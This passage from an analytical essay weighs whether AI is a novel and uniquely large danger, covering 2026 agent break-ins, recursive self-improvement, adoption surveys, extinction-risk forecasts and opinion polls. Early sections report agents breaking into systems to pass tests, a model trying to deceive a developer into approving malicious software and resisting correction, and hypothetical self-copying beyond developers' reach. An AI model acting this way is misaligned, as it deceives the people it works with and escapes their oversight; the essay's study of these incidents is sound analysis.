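- Anthropic said on 23 October that Mythos 5 had tried to deceive a real person into approving malicious software.

Some reported totals are much larger. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but IBTimes UK notes that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that the leading companies were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. How serious that number is depends on whether it includes minor events such as blocked logins.

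People disagree about whether the agents acted on their own. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he dismisses "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and blames a company culture that puts growth before safety. OpenAI had written in August that agents without proper safeguards can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", as quoted in Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Each side has a reason to prefer its own version, since Bonta needs a defendant and OpenAI looks less careless if every laboratory faces the same new danger. To its credit, OpenAI did not blame the agents alone, and concluded that the break-in was a failure of alignment as much as of security. It also found that the behaviour behind the break-in had emerged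 more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

The two accounts are compatible. If a dog's owner leaves the gate open and the dog bites the postman, the owner is to blame, but only because dogs do things nobody tells them to do.

The agents at Hugging Face chose their own means, but the case gives no sign that they had an aim nobody had set. They were looking for answers that would help them pass the test they had been given, and a Hugging Face employee who studied the intrusion told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Choosing the means is still enough to separate AI from everything else in the table, because neither a bomb nor a virus plans another way to its target when someone blocks the first.

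Mythos 5 is the more worrying example. Anthropic told the model during its attack that it was on the "incorrect path" and was dealing with real developers, but still found it "very difficult to shift". This looks much like the persistence that MIRI describes. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to behave this way, but outsiders have not yet confirmed this.

Such behaviour also seems to be rare, with three break-ins in 141,000 runs. However, most of those runs may have offered no way out, and Anthropic found other kinds of misconduct later in the year.

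### Is the loop strong enough?

Most of the evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from AI companies. According to Anthropic's figures in *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the preview release of Claude Code.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect several more of these figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The average Anthropic engineer was merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Staff surveyed in the spring thought Claude had made them roughly four times as productive. When Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions with those of its models, Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

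All of this shows that AI is helping, but people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age, so help alone is not new. Cunningham and his eight co-authors, most of them economists at universities, ask whether the help is strong enough to produce a "self-sustaining acceleration". AI progress would then keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding staff and chips.

Their answer depends on three links in a loop:

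- More research leads to better algorithms. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been tripling each year, so they take the return on research to be about 1.
- Better algorithms lead to more capable models. Each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.
- More capable models lead to more research. Nobody has measured this link properly.

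The loop sustains itself if the product of the three factors is greater than 1. The first two multiply to 6.5, so the third has to be more than about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to speed up Anthropic's research by at least that much.

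For a rough estimate of the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity has risen fourfold over those 16 points, each point corresponds to a rise of about 9 per cent. They consider even this too high, because the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

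At 9 per cent, one extra point eventually leads to about 0.6 of another, which leads to about a third of a point, and so on, until the series fades after adding about a point and a half. At 15 per cent, each point would lead to another whole point and the series would never fade. Szilard's chain reaction works the same way. It dies out if each splitting atom splits fewer than one other on average, and it keeps going if the average is one or more. Physicists could measure that average in a laboratory before anyone built a bomb, but the figure for AI comes from a staff survey.

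The result also depends heavily on when the gain came and how large it was. The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year in which the tools improved a lot. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of those was worth 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. If people's real gain was only twofold, the top of the range in another survey of technical workers, each point was worth about 4 per cent. So the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself when the paper appeared in September, but we can't be very sure, and the loop is getting stronger. In a July research note (METR, 2026), two of the paper's authors said they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

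The loop might weaken again. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest but picks only the low fruit. The comparison fits METR's test of agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had sped up the training 33-fold in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement cost about $2,500 in human work. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for an improvement of about 4 per cent. According to The Decoder, agents have made only small contributions so far. The models had to start from a program that people had already improved many times, so the easy improvements were mostly gone.

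Progress can be fast even if the loop fades, because companies are still expanding their supply of chips more than threefold a year. But it would still depend on those chips, which require money, electricity and permission to build. Local opposition in America stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If the loop did become self-sustaining, stopping construction would no longer be enough to stop the acceleration.

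### A billion users and a quarter of firms

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and about 1.2 billion in September 2026. Over the same period, the US Census Bureau has asked American firms every two weeks whether they use AI, and the share that say they do has risen much more slowly.

The U.S. Census Bureau has changed its survey question about AI twice, which makes the figures harder to compare. EIG, an American think tank, reports that the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 4.6 per cent at the beginning of 2024 to 10 per cent in September 2025. The bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, and the share jumped to 17.3 per cent, presumably because of the new wording. It had reached 24.6 per cent by early October 2026, according to the copy of the data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Later that month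 the bureau changed the question again to comply with Trump's order, asking firms whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, wondered whether this would confuse firms, but apparently it didn't, since the figure on 1 November was 25.0 per cent.

People who think AI is unprecedented give more weight to the 1.2 billion figure and argue that the survey misses much of the use of AI. The survey counts a bakery with three staff the same as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the bureau's own data from the winter of 2025–26, reports that 18 per cent of firms use AI, or 32 per cent when larger employers count for more. Workers also use AI without waiting for their employer to adopt it. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey in which about 41 per cent of people used generative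 AI for work in November 2025. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) claims that 46.6 per cent of businesses have adopted AI, but Ramp is a vendor using its own spending data, so its sample may not be typical.

Narayanan and Kapoor's side reads the same contrast as slow diffusion, and the evidence on how deeply firms use AI supports them. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57 per cent of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. ANI's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of people who had been through the bank's training programme for small firms. Of these, 86 per cent used AI, but only 15 per cent had built it fully into their core operations. Among the firms that used it, 84 per cent said it had not changed the size of their workforce.

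Even so, firms are taking up AI faster than factories took up electric motors. If the Census figure keeps rising at this year's rate, it will pass 50 per cent around the end of 2029, seven years after ChatGPT appeared. American factories got half their mechanical power from electric motors only around 1920, nearly 40 years after Edison's first central station. This comparison overstates AI's lead, because a firm that drafts one email with a chatbot counts as a user, while a factory had to buy the motors. ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* quotes a similarly flawed comparison by the bank UBS, which noted that American e-commerce took 24 years to reach 10 per cent. That figure seems to be a share of retail sales, not of firms. Still, AI does seem to be spreading faster than earlier technologies, helped by the devices those technologies had already put in place.

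### Who is in charge, and what can they undo?

Governments learned about several of the 2026 incidents late. Google disclosed its three incidents only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked, and Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken too long to tell him. Roosevelt did not depend on a company or the press to learn about the Manhattan Project, because his own government ran it.

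But the companies can still be sued under ordinary law. California is suing under an unfair competition statute and the old doctrine of public nuisance, neither of which was created with AI in mind. The state wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its agents and test them in secure conditions, and to make each defendant pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 reported losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. That is a trivial sum for OpenAI, so the testing order would matter far more. No court has ruled yet. People who think AI is a normal technology can cite the case as evidence that existing law already applies to it, though those who disagree can reply that the state didn't sue until four months after the attack.

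People can undo some mistakes but not others. Police can ignore a false tip, and a company can repair its servers. OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. As far as anyone has disclosed, the damage from this year's incidents was repairable, except for stolen information, which has been a problem on the internet for decades.

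Giving up a whole technology is harder than shutting down one part of it. An engineer can cut off a faulty power line in minutes, but no country could now do without electricity. AI may become indispensable in the same way, which would be a normal kind of irreversibility. It would be much less normal if a model copied itself onto computers where its developers couldn't find it. AI would then belong beside the pathogen in the last row of the table, though unlike a pathogen it could plan. None of the cases in the Associated Press timeline went that far.

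### What would count for or against

The evidence supports the novelty claim best on the first question. AI agents find their own ways to reach a goal, including ways their developers would have forbidden, and no earlier technology in the table does this. AI does help improve AI, but the effect is probably not yet strong enough to set it apart. The speed of AI's spread differs only in degree. Software is also privately controlled and easy to copy, but the bomb was neither, so these traits weaken the nuclear comparison more than they support the novelty claim. The case for novelty on irreversible mistakes still rests on a forecast.

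Several things that could happen in the next few years would change this assessment:

- **Self-improvement.** The novelty claim would gain a lot if AI progress kept accelerating while the supply of chips grew more slowly, or if a company published good measurements showing research gains of more than 15 per cent per index point. It would lose ground if progress slowed whenever the supply of chips did.
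- **Acting alone.** An agent that pursued an aim nobody had given it would be new. If models became more capable while break-ins per test run fell, that would suggest ordinary engineering can deal with the problem.
- **Speed.** The share of firms using AI will probably keep rising whoever is right. It would be more informative to know whether those firms use it in most of their work by 2030, and whether national productivity figures show it.
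- **Control.** Narayanan and Kapoor would look right if courts and regulators got companies to change how they test models. They would look wrong if governments kept finding out about serious failures months later.
- **Undoing mistakes.** If a swarm of agents took over much of the internet, as Amodei has warned, and engineers couldn't clear it up within weeks, the last row of the table would need rewriting. If September 2027, the end of the period he gave, passed quietly, that would count against his timing but say little about the danger itself, since he also asked for safeguards that might be the reason nothing happened.

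## How likely a catastrophe is, and whether that makes AI the greatest challenge

A danger can be new without being large. To defend the claim about scale, one has to estimate how likely AI is to do great harm and how great the harm would be. The two estimates are usually multiplied together. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone means 800 million expected deaths, and a 0.4 per cent chance means 32 million. "Expected" means the average over everything that might happen. If history could run a thousand times with a 0.4 per cent risk, AI would kill everyone in about four of the runs and nobody in the others.

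The higher percentage is a little below Hubinger's estimate for the next ten years, and the lower one is close to what a group of unusually accurate forecasters gave in 2022 for the period to 2100. Spread over ten years, 800 million deaths is 80 million a year, more than the roughly 60 million people who now die annually of all causes. Spread over the rest of the century, 32 million deaths is about 400,000 a year, fewer than the roughly 600,000 people malaria kills annually. On the lower figure, the number of deaths gives someone who counts only people alive today no reason to rank AI above malaria.

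### When AI ranks first

The fullest comparison of AI with nuclear war and pandemics comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran between June and October 2022. According to a post that Hadshar wrote with the institute, the tournament included 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting events such as elections and wars. They estimated the chance by 2100 of human extinction and of a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

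The table gives the median estimates from the tournament's report. The experts in each row specialize in that row's danger. The expected deaths are calculated as if a catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth of 8 billion people, so they are minimums.

| Danger | Superforecasters: catastrophe / extinction | Expected deaths | Experts: catastrophe / extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
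| AI | 2.1% / 0.38% | 44 million | 12% / 3% | 312 million |
| Nuclear war | 4% / 0.07% | 37 million | 8% / 0.55% | 104 million |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% / 0.01% | 7 million | 3% / 1% | 96 million |

AI comes first by a wide margin on the experts' figures, but only barely on the superforecasters'. The superforecasters' order depends on the assumption that a catastrophe short of extinction kills a tenth of humanity. If the typical one killed more than about 14 per cent, nuclear war would overtake AI, because the superforecasters thought such a catastrophe more than twice as likely to come from nuclear war as from AI. The table also leaves out disasters well below the tournament's threshold. Covid killed something like 20 million people, so if another pandemic of that size is almost certain this century, it adds about 20 million expected deaths.

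The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked a standing panel to compare AI with all other causes together. In the resulting survey from May and June 2026, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the ranking depends on how fast AI improves. If progress is rapid, meaning that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for a catastrophe from any cause. If progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the figure for AI falls to 2 per cent. The median expert attributes about two thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI in the rapid scenario, more than to all other causes combined, and about 30 per cent in the slow one, where AI may not be the largest single cause.

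Some of that two thirds may overlap with the risk from nuclear war or disease. Panellists who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. If a faulty AI system caused a false alarm and a general launched nuclear missiles in response, the deaths would belong in both the AI and nuclear war rows of the table. This overlap makes AI's share look larger, but it doesn't make the older remedies less useful, because having fewer missiles on alert would still save the same people.

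### Counting people who have not been born

The rankings change again if future people count. About 130 million babies are born each year, so if humanity would otherwise last another thousand years at that rate, extinction would also prevent 130 billion births. On the superforecasters' figures, this raises the expected loss from AI from 44 million lives to about 540 million, and the expected loss from nuclear war from 37 million to about 130 million, a ratio of about four to one. The longer the assumed future, the less catastrophes that fall short of extinction affect the comparison, and the closer the ratio gets to that of the two extinction probabilities, about five to one.

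If humanity's future is long enough, the expected loss from almost any chance of extinction looks overwhelming. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, a one-in-a-million risk would mean an expected loss of 130 million lives, more than the superforecasters' total for nuclear war, which counts only people alive now. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal bliss is reason enough to believe in God. They think this reasoning explains much of the conviction that AI should be the top priority.

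Someone can reject the wager and still care about the future. Philosophers disagree about whether never being born is a loss to anyone, and a person who thinks it isn't can count only the 8 billion people alive today. The calculation also assumes that the survivors of a nuclear war would rebuild. If they never did, nuclear war would also prevent most future lives, and AI would rank less far ahead of it.

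### Ten per cent of what?

Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) quotes Hubinger as saying, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI disaster. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) shortened the period to "this decade", although the article itself had it right. The Irish Times put the date in its headline, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). Spreading the same risk over four years instead of ten more than doubles the average risk per year.

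When asked about the figure on the BBC that same week, Hinton said that 10 per cent within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Headlines tend to report the estimate without that caveat.

Other insiders have gone higher, often with conditions that are easy to lose:

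- Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent. *Will AI kill us all* points out that he gave no time span in the interview it cites.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, as *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes.
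- Nate Soares of MIRI thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years. He told an interviewer that he had not paid into his pension for a decade, according to Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*
- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10 per cent, which he calls "ridiculously high", in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

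Williams's condition matters most. A forecast of what will happen if nobody acts is a reason to act, and it can be accurate even if people do act and no catastrophe follows. A forecast that already allows for regulation estimates the risk that remains, and most of these people don't say which kind they are giving.

Irving and Nanda both appear in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits its sample isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety staff are over-represented. The interviews show that serious people at the leading companies hold these views, but can't show how common the views are.

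The AI Impacts surveys were designed to answer that question. In the latest round, published in September 2026, researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023 estimated the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median answer of 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and a mean of 18.3 per cent. About a quarter of the respondents gave at least 25 per cent.

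The 10 per cent combines the chance of extinction with the chance that people survive but permanently lose control. The size of the second part is unknown, and nobody can convert it into expected deaths. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, well before the break-ins.

Only about one in ten of the researchers replied. If the others had given an average of 2 per cent, the overall average would be below 4 per cent instead of 18. Nothing suggests that they would have, but nobody knows what they think. The survey's average could also be too low, because people at the leading companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list, and several of them are plainly worried. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that critics underrate the method because they misunderstand it.

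Small changes in the wording of a question can produce inconsistent answers. In the previous round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers asked about the same outcome caused specifically by a failure to control AI gave a median of 10 per cent, while those asked about AI advances in general gave 5 per cent. The specific case can't be more likely than the general one that includes it. In the latest round, the median date by which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but the date by which every occupation could be automated was 2098. Wording affects the public's answers even more. People's estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when they were asked for odds instead of percentages, according to a passage from the tournament's report that a reader highlighted in a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting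 Existential Risks"*.

All this makes the popularity of "10 per cent" less impressive. It is a round number that people use to mean "unlikely, but too likely to ignore", and each person who gives it has probably heard others give it and may be partly echoing them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the AI Impacts question in November 2026, and warns that the models are probably echoing published polls.

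### Why the experts and the superforecasters did not converge

The organisers of the 2022 tournament paid participants for being persuasive, hoping they would change one another's minds, but opinions hardly moved. After months of argument, the median AI expert still put the probability of extinction eight times as high as the median superforecaster did. Estimates varied even more within the groups, with a quarter of the AI experts giving 12 per cent or more and a quarter of the superforecasters giving close to zero.

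In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with two groups of 11 people, chosen because they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the "concerned" group gave a 20 per cent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the "sceptical" group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent. The groups read each other's arguments and looked for events before 2030 that would bring their forecasts closer. One of the best candidates was an independent tester finding that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even that would have narrowed the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

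The groups knew each other's arguments, and different predictions about the next few years explained little of their disagreement. They had different views of how the world works. The sceptics expected change to be slow and obstacles to pile up, as they usually have, and wanted strong evidence before believing in something so unusual. The concerned thought that creating something more capable than people was dangerous by default, and wanted strong evidence that it would be safe. Much of the disagreement was also about timing. The groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years instead of the next eighty. The sceptics then put the chance of AI doing severe and lasting damage to humanity at 30 per cent, and the concerned put it at 40 per cent.

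Events since then count somewhat against the slower view. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the 2022 superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. This doesn't justify raising the superforecasters' estimate of extinction in proportion, because solving maths problems is evidence of how fast AI is improving but very little evidence of what it would do to us.

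### Do the numbers mean anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In their 2024 essay, they say a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction by AI.

Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of many similar drivers, but no technology has ever wiped out humanity, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the risk from AI. Astronomers can also use theory to work out how often huge asteroids hit from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has an equivalent theory of how AI companies, governments and future models will behave. Estimates for AI therefore rest on judgement, which we might trust if the forecaster had a good record. But Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that the tournament's forecasters wrote and found the sort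 of speculation anyone might offer. They say the forecasters "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models".

A good record of forecasting elections doesn't help much either, even if the skill carries over. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 per cent. That forecaster will exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better under the logarithmic score, a standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. So nobody's record is long enough to reveal a habit of overestimating rare disasters. Forecasters also have a reason to round up, because the logarithmic score carries a severe penalty for saying "almost never" about something that then happens.

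They also suspect that the people who answer such questions are unusually worried. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The numbers also mean different things to different people. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15 per cent.

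Other critics agree for their own reasons. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses coloured by our wishes, and she has written that estimates are scattered because "we are clueless". In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that counting the deaths AI has caused so far wouldn't help, because the result would probably be a tiny risk for today's systems, not for the future ones that people fear. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, objects that the predictions can't be proved wrong. "Scientific claims require falsifiability", she told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She has a point about Hubinger's figure. Everyone being alive in 2036 wouldn't disprove a 10 per cent estimate, which implies a 90 per cent chance of that outcome.

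The usual reply is that legislators have to decide anyway. A government that does nothing because nobody can estimate the risk is acting as if the risk were low. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1 per cent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology we can't be confident of surviving would justify urgent research and precautions. A commenter there objects that we should start from scepticism and that there is little evidence such a technology is near. That objection is fair, but it justifies lowering the estimate rather than declining to make one.

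How precise the estimate has to be depends on the decision. By the rough calculation used earlier, a one-year delay would save as many lives as it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.075 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent need only believe that the delay would remove about one part in 270 of it. At 0.12 per cent, the delay would have to remove more than 60 per cent of the risk, which is hard to believe of any single year. People with these two estimates can't agree on a pause without settling whose estimate is right. They could still agree on the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as protecting whistleblowers, because these are worth taking at either figure.

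Narayanan and Kapoor overreach when they say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader replied beneath their essay that anyone who can't estimate the risk can't know that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that anyone who wants to limit other people's freedom has to justify it. That is a respectable political principle about who should carry the burden of proof, but it doesn't show how dangerous AI is. The surveys shouldn't be discarded altogether either. Although they are poor evidence about the future, they are decent evidence that many people who build these systems don't regard the danger as silly.

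Forecasts of smaller disasters might eventually help, because people can check them within a few years. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, is part of a project in which AI systems forecast harms from AI, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Harford reports that the AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe that large from any cause at 8.5 per cent by 2050. A good record on thousand-death disasters would be some reason to take their forecasts of larger ones seriously, but not much reason to rely on their forecasts of extinction.

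### Catastrophe without extinction

Many experts find both the alarm and the dismissal excessive. For WIRED's *The AI Safety Debate Has Lost the Plot* (November 2026), a journalist who thought the end of humanity "extremely far-fetched" asked ten experts about their real fears. Almost none of them was cheerful. A philosopher on the panel found extinction "pretty implausible" but said that catastrophic failures were "no longer hypothetical, but imaginable". One panellist feared that armed forces would use unreliable AI models to help operate nuclear weapons. Another said that AI agents could cut the time needed to make a pandemic virus from months to weeks. The panel wasn't unanimous about extinction, since it included Bengio, who signed the 2023 statement on it.

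The main reason to predict something short of extinction is that killing everyone is very hard. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that assembling a virus is like building with Lego without instructions, because one step out of order ruins the whole. Even a successful virus would have to reach people on islands, in submarines and in isolation. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* summarises a 2025 report by RAND, an American think tank, which concluded that safeguards currently prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons. The report added that this could change if AI became part of the chain of decisions.

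People who expect extinction answer that these are obstacles for today's systems or for human terrorists. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project finds it easy to imagine a much cleverer AI tricking someone into making the virus for it, and Soares suggests it could run an automated laboratory itself. An adversary that kept trying after the first attack would also be more dangerous than a single outbreak. These differences are real, but the argument assumes the superintelligence that the sceptics doubt. The middle position is thus mostly a judgement about the next several years and systems like today's, and it is well supported for those.

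Catastrophes short of extinction vary widely in scale. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks a better than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changes. The paper's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina caused losses above that level, so an event can be catastrophic in this sense without being humanity's greatest challenge. FRI's 2026 panel used an even lower threshold of at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median expert gave such an event a 62 per cent chance by 2050.

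AI could be the greatest challenge to humanity without threatening extinction. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about ten times as many people as the Second World War. If AI were the most likely cause of such a disaster, it would be fair to call it the greatest danger of the age, even if everyone were sure that the rest of humanity would survive. But the risk of extinction is the main reason to rank AI above nuclear war, which can also kill hundreds of millions of people and needs no new inventions to do it. Ranking dangers by the risk of killing a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters of 2022 would have put nuclear war first. The median expert of 2026 would put AI first if progress is rapid, but might not if it is slow.

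Counting deaths may also be the wrong measure for much of what people fear. Even after practical countermeasures, the Delphi experts gave five risks a better than 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and two of these were the centralisation of power and the combination of inequality and unemployment. A permanent dictatorship might kill relatively few people, so it would barely affect the calculation at the start of this section, and Gates's fears about work and fairness would add almost nothing to it. Anyone who calls AI the greatest challenge for those reasons doesn't need a P(doom), but does have to explain how many lost livelihoods, or how much lost freedom, would outweigh a nuclear war.

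## Is the significance of AI under- or over-recognised?

Gates is stunned by how little society has noticed about AI, while Huang thinks people hear about little except its dangers. Both could be right, because Gates means that people don't know what the technology can do and Huang is complaining about how often they hear warnings. "Recognition" can mean at least four things:

- Belief: people agree that AI is dangerous or momentous when a pollster asks them.
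- Salience: they rank it above other issues when they have to choose.
- Resources: institutions spend money and staff time on it.
- Action: governments pass binding laws about it and enforce them.

Low public salience doesn't always mean that an issue is neglected. Most people would agree that an asteroid could destroy a city, and hardly anyone votes on the subject, but NASA still spends well over $100 million a year on asteroid defence.

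Whether AI gets too little or too much recognition also depends on the standard, and the four groups set different ones. For MIRI, recognition will fall short until governments are ready to stop everyone from building a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor would compare AI with electricity or the internet, and would rather see officials prepare for fraud and cyberattacks than debate extinction. Critics such as Gebru want attention to go to the people AI already hurts. Huang and Zuckerberg worry about the benefits people could lose. Everyone except MIRI can consistently answer that AI's significance is both under- and over-recognised. For example, a critic may think extinction gets too much attention and wrongful arrests too little.

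### What people say when a pollster asks

Most Americans say they are worried. The highest recent figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published on 30 September. In it, 38 per cent of respondents were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

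That 73 per cent covers a wide range of opinion, since someone who gives extinction a one-in-a-thousand chance could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten survival. When the pollsters asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents doing harm on their own. So although the public shares some of MIRI's alarm, most people do not share its emphasis on AI acting on its own.

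The Politico poll that journalists quoted all autumn offered more finely graded answers. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that Public First, a London firm, questioned 2,064 American adults online between 13 and 15 September. Asked how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17 per cent called it almost certain, 20 per cent significant and 26 per cent moderate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none.

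The median respondent therefore thinks the risk is moderate. The answer options didn't come with numbers, but if "moderate" means something like 10 per cent, the typical American agrees with the typical AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey. The 17 per cent who are almost certain are much more pessimistic than most researchers, while the 22 per cent at the other end are closer to the superforecasters.

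Most Americans also think AI is developing too fast. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent said so, while 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. About three quarters of Democrats said "too fast", as did about half of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

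Support for a complete halt depends on the alternatives offered. Politico's poll asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, and 48 per cent chose the pause. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options. In that poll, 47 per cent wanted to slow down, and only 30 per cent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, also reported that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they were optimistic about what AI could do for science.

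### Has worry grown since 2023?

Pollsters asked similar questions in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT launched. YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,415 adults whether AI threatened humanity's future.

| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
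| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | AI threatens humanity's future | 61% |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The figure rises 27 points between the first row and the last, but barely changes between the two middle rows. The two polls from September 2026 came out only two weeks apart and differ by ten points, so wording and method probably explain a good part of any difference between years. Worry seems likely to have grown, since the YouGov and Quinnipiac questions offered the same kind of answers, but "will end the human race" is a much harder statement to accept than "could potentially threaten".

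It is safer to compare answers to the same question from the same pollster. In September, 53 per cent of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34 per cent expected more good than harm. The figures had hardly changed since March, although the break-ins and Coxon's resignation came in between. The question was about daily life, so it could have missed a change in people's fear of extinction. But the results give no sign that the events of the summer turned the public against AI, and much of the public was against it already.

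### What people put first

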